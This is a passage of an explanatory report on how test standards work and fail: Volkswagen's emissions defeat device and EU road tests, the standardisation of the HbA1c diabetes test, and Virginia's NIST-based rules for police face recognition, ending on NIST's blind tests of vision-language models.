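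The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Volkswagen Violations* defines a defeat device as any device that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emission control system. In a modern car, it can be a few lines of software that run the exhaust treatment fully during a test and reduce it afterwards. American and European law both prohibit defeat devices. The European ban has an exception for protecting the engine from damage, which manufacturers have used to defend software that reduces exhaust treatment in cool weather. This has made it harder in Europe to decide which devices are illegal.

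Volkswagen's software went well beyond that boundary. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the vehicle's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers the wheels spin while the steering wheel barely moves, and a computer can easily recognise a published speed trace.

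### The road tests in California

By the early 2010s, the European Commission's research centre had found that diesel cars exceeded European NOx limits on the road by an average of four to seven times. The ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how diesels sold in the United States would perform. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

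Thompson and colleagues tested three cars, which they did not name. Scientific American later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team sampled the exhaust as each car drove, mainly with a portable emissions measurement system, the Horiba OBS-2200. The system, its gas bottles and other equipment added roughly 150 kg to each Volkswagen. The team drove each car on up to five routes, on a motorway, in three cities and up a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle.

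The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, tested the two Volkswagens on rollers in its certification laboratory, which let the team check the portable analyser against laboratory instruments. The American limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Car | NOx control | Laboratory, US city cycle (g/km) | Urban Los Angeles (g/km) | Mountain route (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
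| Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | 0.022 | 0.989 | 1.505 |
| Passat | Urea injection | 0.016 | 0.809 | 0.671 |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | Not tested | 0.070 | 0.409 |

Across the routes, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed near or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The Los Angeles figures are the most informative because that route closely follows the one regulators used to develop the American city cycle. The Jetta emitted about 23 times the limit there, but only half the limit when it drove the official cycle on rollers. The engines were also warm at the start of the road tests, which normally lowers NOx.

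The report did not accuse anyone of cheating. It suggested that the difference between the Passat and the BMW could be due to an undersized catalyst, different control strategies, or sparing use of urea so that owners would refill less often. The researchers took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the cars were working as intended. They declined to generalise to other diesels because they had tested only three cars.

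But they had given regulators something specific to investigate. After EPA and CARB demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, and Volkswagen had sold many more in Europe.

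### A new cycle and a test without a script

The EU replaced the laboratory cycle and added a road test. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, or WLTP, became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. Its cycle takes half an hour, covers about twice the distance of the NEDC, and has higher speeds and less idling. The procedure also has tighter rules, including on road load. But it is still a fixed, public test on rollers, so software could recognise it too.

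In the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) road test, a driver takes the car onto public roads with a portable analyser attached. The trip has to include urban, rural and motorway driving within set bounds, but it follows no fixed speed trace that the car's software could recognise. Before the scandal, a Commission working group was considering both road tests and randomly generated laboratory cycles. Its members supplied nearly all the European data for an ICCT (2014) study of 15 diesel cars on 97 trips.

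The road test is harder to cheat than a laboratory test, but it is also harder to repeat. On the motorway route in California, the Jetta emitted 0.41 g/km of NOx in light traffic, at an average of 78 km/h, and 0.81 g/km in the rush hour, at an average of 42 km/h. Traffic explained only part of the difference, because the car's particle filter also went through a cleaning phase during the rush-hour run. Another laboratory could not have reproduced either result exactly. Portable analysers are also less accurate than laboratory ones.

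The Commission dealt with this through a conformity factor, which is multiplied by the legal limit to give the highest result allowed on the road. The Euro 6 limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, so the initial factor of 2.1 allowed 168 mg/km. The next factor was to be 1.5, which allows 120 mg/km. The Commission has since lowered the factor more than once, and a factor of 1.43 allows about 114 mg/km.

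The factor of 2.1 was looser to give manufacturers time to adapt, whereas the margin in 1.43 is meant to cover measurement error. The 1.43 factor is still a decision rule that favours the manufacturer. Suppose the analyser can err by 34 mg/km in either direction. A car that actually emits 80 mg/km might show 114, and failing it would be unfair. But a car that emits 114 also passes if the analyser is exact, and one that emits 140 can pass if the analyser reads too low. To be sure that every car that passed met the limit, a regulator would have to fail any car with a reading above about 46 mg/km.

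### Whether the factor changed the law

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which have to deal with the polluted air, asked the EU's General Court to annul the factors. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had set the limit of 80 in legislation. The Commission had the power only to fill in technical details, and the cities argued that it had used this power to raise the limit.

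In December 2018 the court agreed that the Commission had no power to amend the Euro 6 limits when it introduced the road test, EUbusiness reported. According to a legal commentary by Tati, the court also found that the Commission had been wrong to defend its choice of correction factor. The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed. In June 2021 Michal Bobek, an advocate general who advises the higher court, recommended dismissing the appeals. He considered that the Commission had unlawfully altered the limits, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Bobek* (2021).

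The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, nevertheless set the annulment aside in January 2022. It ruled that the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). It therefore never decided whether the factor had relaxed the limit.

Many diesels were emitting several times the limit on the road, so even a ceiling of 168 would tighten the rules, and an immediate ceiling of 80 might have kept many models off the market. This gave the Commission a practical case for a transition period, which the legislature could have granted openly. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* attributes the extra time to industry lobbying. A margin for measurement error is easier to defend as a technical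 detail, provided that it matches the equipment's known error and shrinks as the equipment improves.

### Meters in every new car

RDE limits NOx and particle emissions, but the official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory. To check whether that figure stays realistic, the EU has required a fuel-consumption meter in every new combustion and hybrid car since 2021. The meter records the car's lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers collect the readings during servicing, and since 2023 national authorities have collected them at periodic inspections, if the owner consents. Under the Euro 7 standard, which began to apply to new models on 29 November 2026, cars must transmit the data wirelessly. The European Commission's first report on the meters notes that national authorities must also retest cars already on the road to check their official WLTP values.

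In that report, petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7 per cent more CO2 than their official figures and diesels 18.1 per cent more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The sample covered only about 5 per cent of the petrol cars registered that year and 10 per cent of the diesels. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) had readings from about 8 million cars and put the average gap for combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, at 18 per cent for 2021 and 19 per cent for 2023.

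The new cycle has clearly narrowed the gap. On Spritmonitor.de, the only source that covers both tests, the gap peaked at around 37 per cent under the NEDC and was 11 to 12 per cent for cars registered from 2021 to 2023. It is slowly growing again. Díaz and colleagues estimate that cars with combustion engines emitted only 1 per cent less on the road in 2023 than in 2018, while their official emissions fell by 16 per cent.

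Plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that owners can charge, are much further from their official figures. The newest official data, published in September 2026 in the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026), cover about 9 million cars registered since 2021. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km of CO2 on the road, compared with 24 g/km in the test. Combustion cars averaged 169 g/km on the road. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport and wants stricter rules, but its result is consistent with that of Díaz and colleagues, who found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times as much on the road as in the test.

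Most of this gap comes from the official figure's utility factor, the share of driving that regulators assume will use the battery. With a utility factor of 85 per cent, a car that emits 160 g/km with its engine running and nothing on battery power has an official figure of 24 g/km. If its owner drives only a quarter of the distance on the battery, it actually emits 120 g/km. A longer electric range raises the utility factor and lowers the official figure, whether or not the owner charges the car more often.

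The EU lowered its utility factors in 2025 and planned to lower them again from 29 November 2026. T&E's *Still smoking* found that manufacturers had offset three-quarters of the first correction's effect on upgraded models by extending those models' electric range. Carmakers lobbied against the second correction and say that drivers now cover more distance on electricity. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT in Europe, rejected that claim in electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), and the meter readings so far support him. The day before the second correction was due, the Commission proposed keeping the 2025 factors until January 2030, as Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. After that, the Commission would use real driving data for models that qualify.

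## The HbA1c blood test for diabetes

HbA1c is a form of haemoglobin that shows how high a person's blood sugar has been over the past two or three months. When medical laboratories began testing for it, they had no shared standard comparable to the gram, which emissions laboratories use to measure nitrogen oxides. Each maker's device measured something slightly different, so for nearly two decades a patient's result depended heavily on which device the laboratory had bought.

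### Why HbA1c reflects weeks of blood sugar

People with diabetes have too much glucose in their blood because their bodies make too little insulin or respond poorly to it. Over years, the excess damages small blood vessels, notably in the eyes and kidneys. A single glucose reading is a poor guide to the risk of this damage because glucose rises and falls with every meal.

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, changes more slowly than the blood's glucose level. Glucose attaches to it without the help of an enzyme, in the same reaction that browns toast, as Sacks explains in *Hemoglobin A1c in Diabetes*. Haemoglobin becomes HbA1c when glucose attaches to the amino acid valine at the end of the protein's beta chain. The bond is practically permanent and forms at a rate proportional to the glucose concentration.

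A red cell lives for about 120 days, so a blood sample contains cells of every age up to about four months. The share of their haemoglobin that has become HbA1c reflects average glucose over the previous 8 to 12 weeks. The last month counts for about half of the result, because most of the cells were already circulating then. Patients don't have to fast and can be tested at any time of day.

### One blood sample, many results

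Several companies launched tests in 1978. Some tests measured HbA1c itself, some measured a broader fraction called HbA1, and others measured all haemoglobin with glucose attached anywhere on the molecule. They also had no common calibration. Sacks cites a sample that measured 4.0 per cent by one method and 8.1 per cent by another. By current criteria, 4.0 per cent is normal and 8.1 per cent indicates poorly controlled diabetes.

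The College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body, runs a survey that sends identical specimens to many laboratories and compares their results. In 1989 it improved the survey by changing the specimen material and grouping results by what each method measured. Some methods then agreed better, but *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results* (Naito, Goldstein and colleagues, 1991) still found the variability within and between types of method "very great".

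*Standardization of glycohemoglobin results and reference values in whole-blood* (Weykamp, Penders and colleagues, 1995) compared results from 103 laboratories, which between them used 20 methods to test the same two blood samples. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, was 16 per cent for a sample at about 5 per cent HbA1c and 11 per cent for one at about 9 per cent. If the results followed a bell curve, 95 per cent of laboratories would have put the first sample between 3.4 and 6.6 per cent, a range that runs from healthy to diabetic. The laboratories also tested two freeze-dried samples, which the researchers used to recalibrate everyone's results. This cut the coefficients of variation to 9 and 6 per cent, so much of the disagreement came from calibration and could be fixed.

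### The trial that tied one scale to patients' health

Laboratories could have agreed on any of the 20 methods, but the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), a nine-year American study published in 1993, gave them a reason to prefer one. It randomly assigned people with type 1 diabetes to conventional or intensive insulin treatment. Intensive treatment lowered HbA1c by about two percentage points and greatly reduced damage to small blood vessels. The risks of eye and kidney disease rose in proportion to a patient's average HbA1c.

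The trial validated HbA1c against patient outcomes in two ways. HbA1c predicted which patients would develop complications, and patients whose doctors set out to lower it had fewer of them. An observational study could have shown that HbA1c predicts complications, but not that treatment aimed at lowering it reduces them.

Because different methods gave different results, the trial's organisers had a single laboratory measure every sample. The evidence therefore applied to that laboratory's measurements. A doctor who wanted to keep a patient below 7 per cent because of the trial's findings at that level could not do so with a device that might show 6 or 9 per cent for the same blood.

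A British trial later extended the finding to type 2 diabetes. Average HbA1c was 7.0 per cent with intensive treatment and 7.9 per cent with conventional treatment, and the intensively treated patients had about 25 per cent fewer small-vessel complications. But three later trials of tight control in older patients at higher risk found no reduction in deaths, and in one of them more patients died under intensive treatment. HbA1c is a well-validated guide to eye and kidney damage, but lowering it as far as possible is not necessarily best for every patient.

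### How the American programme works

In April 1993 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee to let ordinary laboratories relate their results to the trial's. According to NGSP's *Background*, a history of the resulting programme, the trial's equipment was still running for a follow-up study. The subcommittee recommended the trial's method as an interim reference while chemists looked for a better one.

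The simplest plan, sending every laboratory the same "universal calibrator" (a sample of known value), worked for some methods but not others. Processing blood to preserve it can change how a device responds to it, so a device calibrated on processed blood may misread a patient's fresh blood. The subcommittee proposed that manufacturers calibrate each device in whatever way suited it and prove the result on fresh blood. The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, now called NGSP, began putting this into practice in 1996. It copied the design of an existing network for cholesterol.

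At the top, a central laboratory and its backup laboratories still run the trial's method. Secondary reference laboratories compare their results with the central laboratory's every month and work with the manufacturers. This makes a patient's result traceable to the DCCT.

After a manufacturer calibrates its device, it and a secondary laboratory each test 40 samples of fresh blood, or of blood frozen while fresh, and send their results to the programme's coordinating office for analysis. To pass, the device must come within 5 per cent of the laboratory's value on at least 36 of the 40 samples. If the laboratory measures 6.5 per cent HbA1c, the device must read between about 6.2 and 6.8 per cent. The certificate lasts a year. If a device fails, NGSP requires the manufacturer to find the cause, fix it and explain how the fix will reach existing users. After a second failure, the manufacturer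 must wait a year to try again. Laboratories can also seek certification, and those that run clinical trials must meet a stricter limit of 37 out of 40 and undergo quarterly checks.

NGSP has tightened its limits as devices have improved. From 2014 to 2018 a manufacturer needed 37 results within 6 per cent, according to NGSP's news archive. The present rule, in force since January 2019, requires one fewer result within the limit but sets a narrower limit. No law makes certification compulsory, but the American Diabetes Association recommends that laboratories use certified methods. The programme has also become international. In the year to June 2011 it certified 106 methods, most of them sold worldwide, according to NGSP meeting minutes.

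Manufacturers usually run the certification test at their own site, with one well-maintained instrument and one batch of chemicals, so certification may not show how a method performs in ordinary laboratories. The CAP survey checks this by sending laboratories fresh blood three times a year, with target values from the reference laboratories. The variation across all laboratories and methods was 3.5 to 4.2 per cent in 2010. In the second survey of 2026, with about 2,500 laboratories, it was 2.5 to 2.7 per cent, according to Rohlfing (2026), in *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data*. Rohlfing coordinates the NGSP network and so has a stake in its success, but a separate European trial also had good results. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* reports that the trial found low bias overall across 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries, although individual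 laboratories still differed.

US federal rules on laboratory testing have set a limit for HbA1c only since 1 January 2025. They allow a laboratory to miss the target by up to 8 per cent, which is looser than the 6 per cent limit CAP requires for its own accreditation (NGSP, 2026). In 2018, CAP's *2018 GH5 A hemaglobin discussion* announced a cut to 5 per cent for 2020, but the 2026 survey still used 6 per cent.

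### A chemical definition and a dispute over units

The NGSP made results comparable without defining exactly what the test measured. Its reference method counted some other substances along with HbA1c. Japan and Sweden had chosen different reference methods for their own programmes, so the same blood still gave different numbers in different countries.

In 1995, the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) set up a working group, which defined HbA1c by its molecular structure, as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached to the valine at the end of one or both beta chains. In the IFCC's reference method, a laboratory uses an enzyme to cut a fragment six amino acids long from that end of each beta chain. It then separates the fragments and measures the amounts with and without glucose, using mass spectrometry or capillary electrophoresis. To calibrate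 the equipment, chemists mix pure HbA1c and pure ordinary haemoglobin in known proportions. The IFCC approved the method in July 2001.

The procedure is too laborious for routine testing, so a network of laboratories uses it to assign values to batches of blood, which manufacturers then use to calibrate their devices. The procedure gained legal force in Europe through a 1998 directive on diagnostic devices, which required manufacturers to trace their calibration to a higher-order reference where one existed. For HbA1c, that reference was the IFCC method, according to NGSP's *International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) Standardization of HbA1c*.

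The purer method gave results 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the NGSP's. A patient at 8 per cent on the familiar scale, who probably needs stronger treatment, would have had an IFCC result of about 6.4 per cent and might have thought all was well. In 2007 the IFCC therefore recommended a different unit, millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol), whose values nobody could mistake for the old percentages. The two networks compared many samples and derived a conversion:

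NGSP % = 0.09148 × (mmol/mol) + 2.152

For 48 mmol/mol, the first term is 0.09148 × 48 = 4.391. Adding 2.152 gives 6.543, or about 6.5 per cent. The constant means that blood with no HbA1c would still read about 2.2 per cent on the old scale, roughly the contribution of the other substances, if the line held that far down. The constant also makes laboratories look more consistent in percentages than in the new units, because it raises the result without adding to the scatter. One sample in the 2026 survey had a variation of 2.6 per cent on the NGSP scale, equivalent to nearly 4 per cent in mmol/mol.

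The new units were arguably more accurate, but supporters of the old ones could point out that the trials and treatment targets used percentages and that patients were used to them. A third proposal was to convert HbA1c into average glucose, because patients already knew glucose readings from their home meters. A study of 507 people produced a formula for this, but HbA1c explained only 84 per cent of the variation in their average glucose, so the converted figure could be misleading for an individual.

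In 2010 the IFCC and the main diabetes associations agreed that the IFCC method was the only valid anchor and that laboratories should report both units. According to Weykamp's 2013 review, *HbA1c*, most found this impractical and report only one. The United States kept percentages, while Britain made mmol/mol its clinical standard from June 2011 (*Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials*). Using different units does little harm while the conversion between them stays stable, so the networks compare samples twice a year to check it. In *The IFCC reference measurement system for HbA1c* (2008), Weykamp, John and colleagues found no drift against the NGSP scale, though the Japanese scale had moved by 0.03 percentage points a year.

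### From monitoring to diagnosis

For most of this time, doctors used HbA1c to monitor people already diagnosed with diabetes, and used glucose tests to find new cases. Diagnosis depends on a fixed threshold, and one for HbA1c would have been useless when different laboratories' results for the same blood could differ by three points.

In 2009 an international expert committee recommended diagnosing diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5 per cent or more. Weykamp attributes this to better standardisation and to new data on retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes causes. An analysis of more than 28,000 people had found that retinopathy became more common from about that level. The American Diabetes Association included the threshold in its standards for 2010. The World Health Organization followed in 2011, on condition that laboratories had strict quality assurance and used tests aligned with the international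 reference. The US Food and Drug Administration did not let a company market an HbA1c test specifically for diagnosis until May 2013. This may have changed little in practice because, according to Sacks in Healio's *Scientific organizations collaborate to improve assay reliability* (2013), doctors don't know which method their laboratory will use, and laboratories usually don't know why a doctor ordered the test.

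Small biases matter more for diagnosis than for monitoring. The reference laboratories measured one sample in the 2026 survey at 6.34 per cent, just below the threshold for diagnosis. The 205 laboratories using the Tosoh G8, a widely used analyser, averaged 6.55 for the same sample, while 190 laboratories using Vitros analysers averaged 6.17. Someone with that blood would probably be diagnosed with diabetes on a result from the first group but not on one from the second. Doctors normally confirm a diagnosis with another test if the patient has no symptoms, but repeating HbA1c at the same laboratory would repeat the bias, which a glucose test would avoid.

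### Anaemia, haemoglobin variants and differences between populations

Even an accurate HbA1c measurement can mislead a doctor about glucose if the patient's red cells have unusually short or long lives. Haemolytic anaemia destroys red cells early, leaving less time for glucose to attach, so HbA1c is low even when blood sugar is high. Blood loss, transfusions and some treatments for kidney disease have the same effect. Iron deficiency tends to raise the result, although a study of 10,535 American adults found only small shifts. Better calibration cannot correct these effects, because the laboratory has already measured HbA1c correctly. Doctors usually test glucose directly in these patients, and the World Health Organization advises against using HbA1c for diagnosis in people with anaemia, kidney failure and several other conditions, including pregnancy. Tests of other blood proteins do not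 depend on how long red cells live, but no trial has linked them to complications as firmly as HbA1c.

Inherited variants of haemoglobin, such as the one that causes sickle cell disease, are a problem partly because some devices measure HbA1c inaccurately when a variant is present. This can happen even though carriers of a single copy usually have red cells with a normal lifespan and haemoglobin that picks up glucose normally. In a 2019 CAP survey, 87.1 per cent of laboratories came within the limit for a sample from a carrier of the sickle variant, compared with 94.0 to 97.9 per cent for the other four samples. For the worst method, the figure was 60 per cent, according to CAP's *2019 hemoglobin A1c results and HbAS specimen*. Manufacturers have redesigned many devices to handle the common variants, and the NGSP publishes which methods each variant affects. That information helps only if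 the laboratory has reason to suspect a variant, and some methods do not reveal one.

Differences between populations are harder to resolve. Average HbA1c is higher in African American, Hispanic and Asian people than in white people, by up to 0.4 percentage points. Some researchers think this reflects higher glucose. Others suspect differences in how long red cells live or how readily glucose attaches to haemoglobin, in which case a single threshold would diagnose too many people in some groups. A difference of 0.4 points is about twice the bias of the Tosoh analyser near the diagnostic threshold, which is large enough to change who gets a diagnosis, though Sacks calls the differences small and their clinical importance unproven. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare how often people in each group develop complications at the same HbA1c.

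## Face recognition: a government test named in a state law

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, compares the list with one from another photograph, and scores how similar the two faces are. The system's owner chooses a threshold and treats any score at or above it as a match. As with HbA1c, a single threshold can work differently for different populations.

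NIST, the US agency that keeps the national references for physical units, also tests face recognition software. In 2022 Virginia made a NIST score a condition for police use of the software. The law expired in July 2026.

### How NIST runs the tests

A developer anywhere in the world can send NIST a program for free. NIST tests the program without examining how it works, using photographs that the developer never sees, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to one of these tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

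The test procedure is public, but the photographs are withheld, which largely prevents developers from training on them. A developer can still learn a little from the scores by submitting one version after another.

In one-to-one verification, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In a one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a gallery, such as a police collection of mugshots, and returns the most similar faces. A false match, or false positive, occurs when the software matches two different people. A false non-match, or false negative, occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. A true positive rate of 98 per cent means the software misses 2 per cent of genuine matches.

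Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other. NIST reports both for one-to-one comparisons. For example, one algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08 per cent of pairs of border photographs showing the same person, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons.

For searches, the owner can also set the threshold to zero. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, however poor the resemblance, and a person reviews them. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls this "investigation", and it suits detectives working through leads after a crime. Automated uses such as boarding an aircraft need a higher threshold because nobody checks each result.

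### A search of a million faces

Even a low false match rate can make a false match likely when a search involves many comparisons. Police might search a gallery of a million people for someone who is not in it. At a false match rate of one in a million, each comparison has a 0.999999 chance of correctly finding no match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match. To reduce this to 1 per cent, police would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million.

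The calculation applies to software that runs a search as a series of separate one-to-one comparisons. Some algorithms work differently, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that their errors have to be measured in actual searches.

### The Virginia clause

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. The 2022 act replaced that ban with a list of permitted uses, such as identifying a suspect, a crime victim or a missing person. It also made Virginia the first state to require a NIST evaluation for face recognition software used by police, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

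The Code of Virginia sets the requirement for campus police in *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* and for the State Police in a parallel section. The state's purchasing division could approve only software that NIST had evaluated in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm had to have scored "at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one dataset relevant to its intended use and shown "minimal performance variations across demographics". Approved vendors had to submit results from NIST every year to confirm that they still complied.

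When the act expired on 1 July 2026, the 2021 wording returned to the code, so campus police again need express permission from a statute. The 2021 act put local police under the same restriction, according to the summary by VPAP (2021), a site that tracks Virginia politics.

Even officials sometimes described the clause inaccurately. The *2026 Legislative Update* from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, written to train prosecutors and police, describes a requirement of 98 per cent true positives across all demographic groups. That would have been much stricter than the actual clause, which required 98 per cent in one dataset and "minimal" variation across groups.

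### What the 98 per cent left open

The clause set no limit on false positives. A program that declared every pair of faces a match would score 100 per cent on true positives but be useless. In one-to-one tests, NIST prevents this by fixing the false match rate before it counts the misses, but the legislature did not specify a rate.

State officials had to fill the gaps. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) approved algorithms that reached 98 per cent on at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or three of its one-to-many datasets. For searches, it used results labelled "R=1, T=0", where a search succeeds if the right person is the top candidate and the threshold is zero. With a zero threshold, every search returns candidates, even for someone who is not in the gallery, so an algorithm could meet Virginia's standard at a setting where the false positive rate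 is always 100 per cent.

This setting was reasonable for detective work, provided that someone examined the candidates carefully. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* also required the State Police to write a model policy that included confirmation by a second examiner, and it barred police from citing a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. But the safety of the system then depended heavily on the examiners, whose accuracy NIST's score does not measure.

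The directive also let an algorithm qualify on one-to-one results alone, although the statute covered software for identifying people, which usually means searching a gallery of photographs. The directive did not specify which datasets counted as relevant. Passing on five datasets is harder than passing on one, but an algorithm could still qualify on images much clearer than those police often have.

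Face recognition accuracy depends heavily on image quality. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, describes a "capture envelope" of pose, lighting, resolution and other conditions within which the software works. Grother tested ten algorithms on his own face by adding a 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. Some photographs of him, including one with his head turned 90 degrees, retrieved the portrait as a strong first match, but with others the software failed to place him among the first 50 candidates. Poor images can also cause false matches. When Grother compared a face only 32 by 24 pixels with a different person's, the software gave a high similarity score. A 98 per cent score on mugshots is therefore weak evidence of how well the software will identify someone in a blurred frame from a shop camera.

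The test's name in the clause also went out of date, which was a more trivial problem. NIST has since split the Face Recognition Vendor Test into two programmes, and the part that identifies people is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Virginia never updated the name, and the 2025 directive still used the old one. This apparently did little harm, since officials kept approving software. Virginia took a greater risk by citing a continuing programme, whereas the American crash-test rules cite a fixed set of dummy drawings. If NIST had switched to harder or easier photographs, the 98 per cent requirement would have become stricter or looser without a vote in Virginia.

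### Errors that differ between groups

The main evidence on demographic differences comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four government collections: American mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshots had records of race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

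The testers held each algorithm's threshold constant across groups, as most owners of face recognition systems do. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In the immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs affect these rates. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. False positive rates were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

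A test of true positives detects only the smaller of these differences. An algorithm that misses 0.5 per cent of genuine matches in one group and 1.5 per cent in another passes a 98 per cent test for both, however far apart their false match rates are. Virginia's second condition, on "minimal" variation, could have covered false matches, but neither the statute nor the directive defined "minimal" or specified which error the condition applied to.

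The 2019 results also partly support the view that good software can avoid the problem, since some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The researchers add that such differences don't matter when the threshold is zero, because the software returns the same number of candidates for everyone. The result then depends on how well people judge the candidates, and the researchers cite evidence that this ability varies and can be poor.

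NIST still publishes demographic results for each one-to-one algorithm, in tables last updated in March 2025. It sets a threshold that gives about one false match per 33,000 comparisons overall, then reports the best and worst rates among demographic groups. In June 2026 Grother presented one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. When both men came from the same part of the world, the false match rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 for Eastern Europe to 1 in 1,550 for West Africa, a fifteenfold difference. If these rates held in a search against 1,000 men of the same region and age group, the chance of at least one false match would be about 4 per cent for an Eastern European and 48 per cent for a West African.

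The best algorithms have nevertheless become much more accurate overall, and companies advertise their results. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in NIST's latest one-to-many test and said this confirmed its leadership. NIST does not certify or endorse products, but a high place in its published results helps a company sell software.

### Whether a laboratory score is enough for police work

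Supporters of Virginia's law presented the NIST requirement as a guarantee of quality. The Security Industry Association, whose members include makers of facial recognition technology, wrote that many people consider such an evaluation essential. NIST also periodically carried out the State Police's quality assurance testing, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025).

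NIST's own advice was more cautious. Grother and colleagues recommend that owners measure the accuracy of the algorithm they use on their own images. It can also be unclear exactly which version is in use. In their 2022 report, the State Police named a tested algorithm but added that routine maintenance updated the software automatically. The Virginia Department of General Services later told police to confirm with the vendor that their version had met the threshold. It also warned that fair outcomes depend on trained examiners and sound investigation as well as accuracy.

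Civil liberties groups opposed the law. Gizmodo quoted Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group, calling the software "broken, biased". A legal commentary, *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, listed the 98 per cent clause among shortcomings that might disproportionately affect people of colour. "Broken" is hard to reconcile with how well the best algorithms perform on good photographs, but the commentary's concern is consistent with NIST's findings on false matches. The American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia objected instead that the bill would give more agencies access to millions of images, including some from social media. Greater accuracy would not address that objection, because it makes surveillance more effective.

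Virginia's experience provides little evidence because police hardly used the software. The Department of Criminal Justice Services found that no police department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024, but in a survey with 154 usable responses, three departments said they had used it. Two had withheld their data to protect investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. Departments that had never considered the technology most often cited a lack of money, and only a few mentioned the state's policy or reporting rules. The State Police reported no use from 2022 to 2024 and gave up its system in March 2024. The legislature had asked for an analysis of accuracy across demographic groups, but the agency had no data to analyse.

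### Blind tests for vision-language models

In July 2026 NIST applied the same method to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests these models on data their developers cannot see. AITE is separate from NIST's written guidance on language model benchmarks, which others can apply themselves.

Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST protects both as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. The programme began with three tasks, and lower scores are better on all of them. The first results, from a model that NIST calls only "Example Model 1", appear in *AITE Test Results*.

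| Task | What the model must decide | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | Whether an image shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome variants | Whether software has identified all the listed variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
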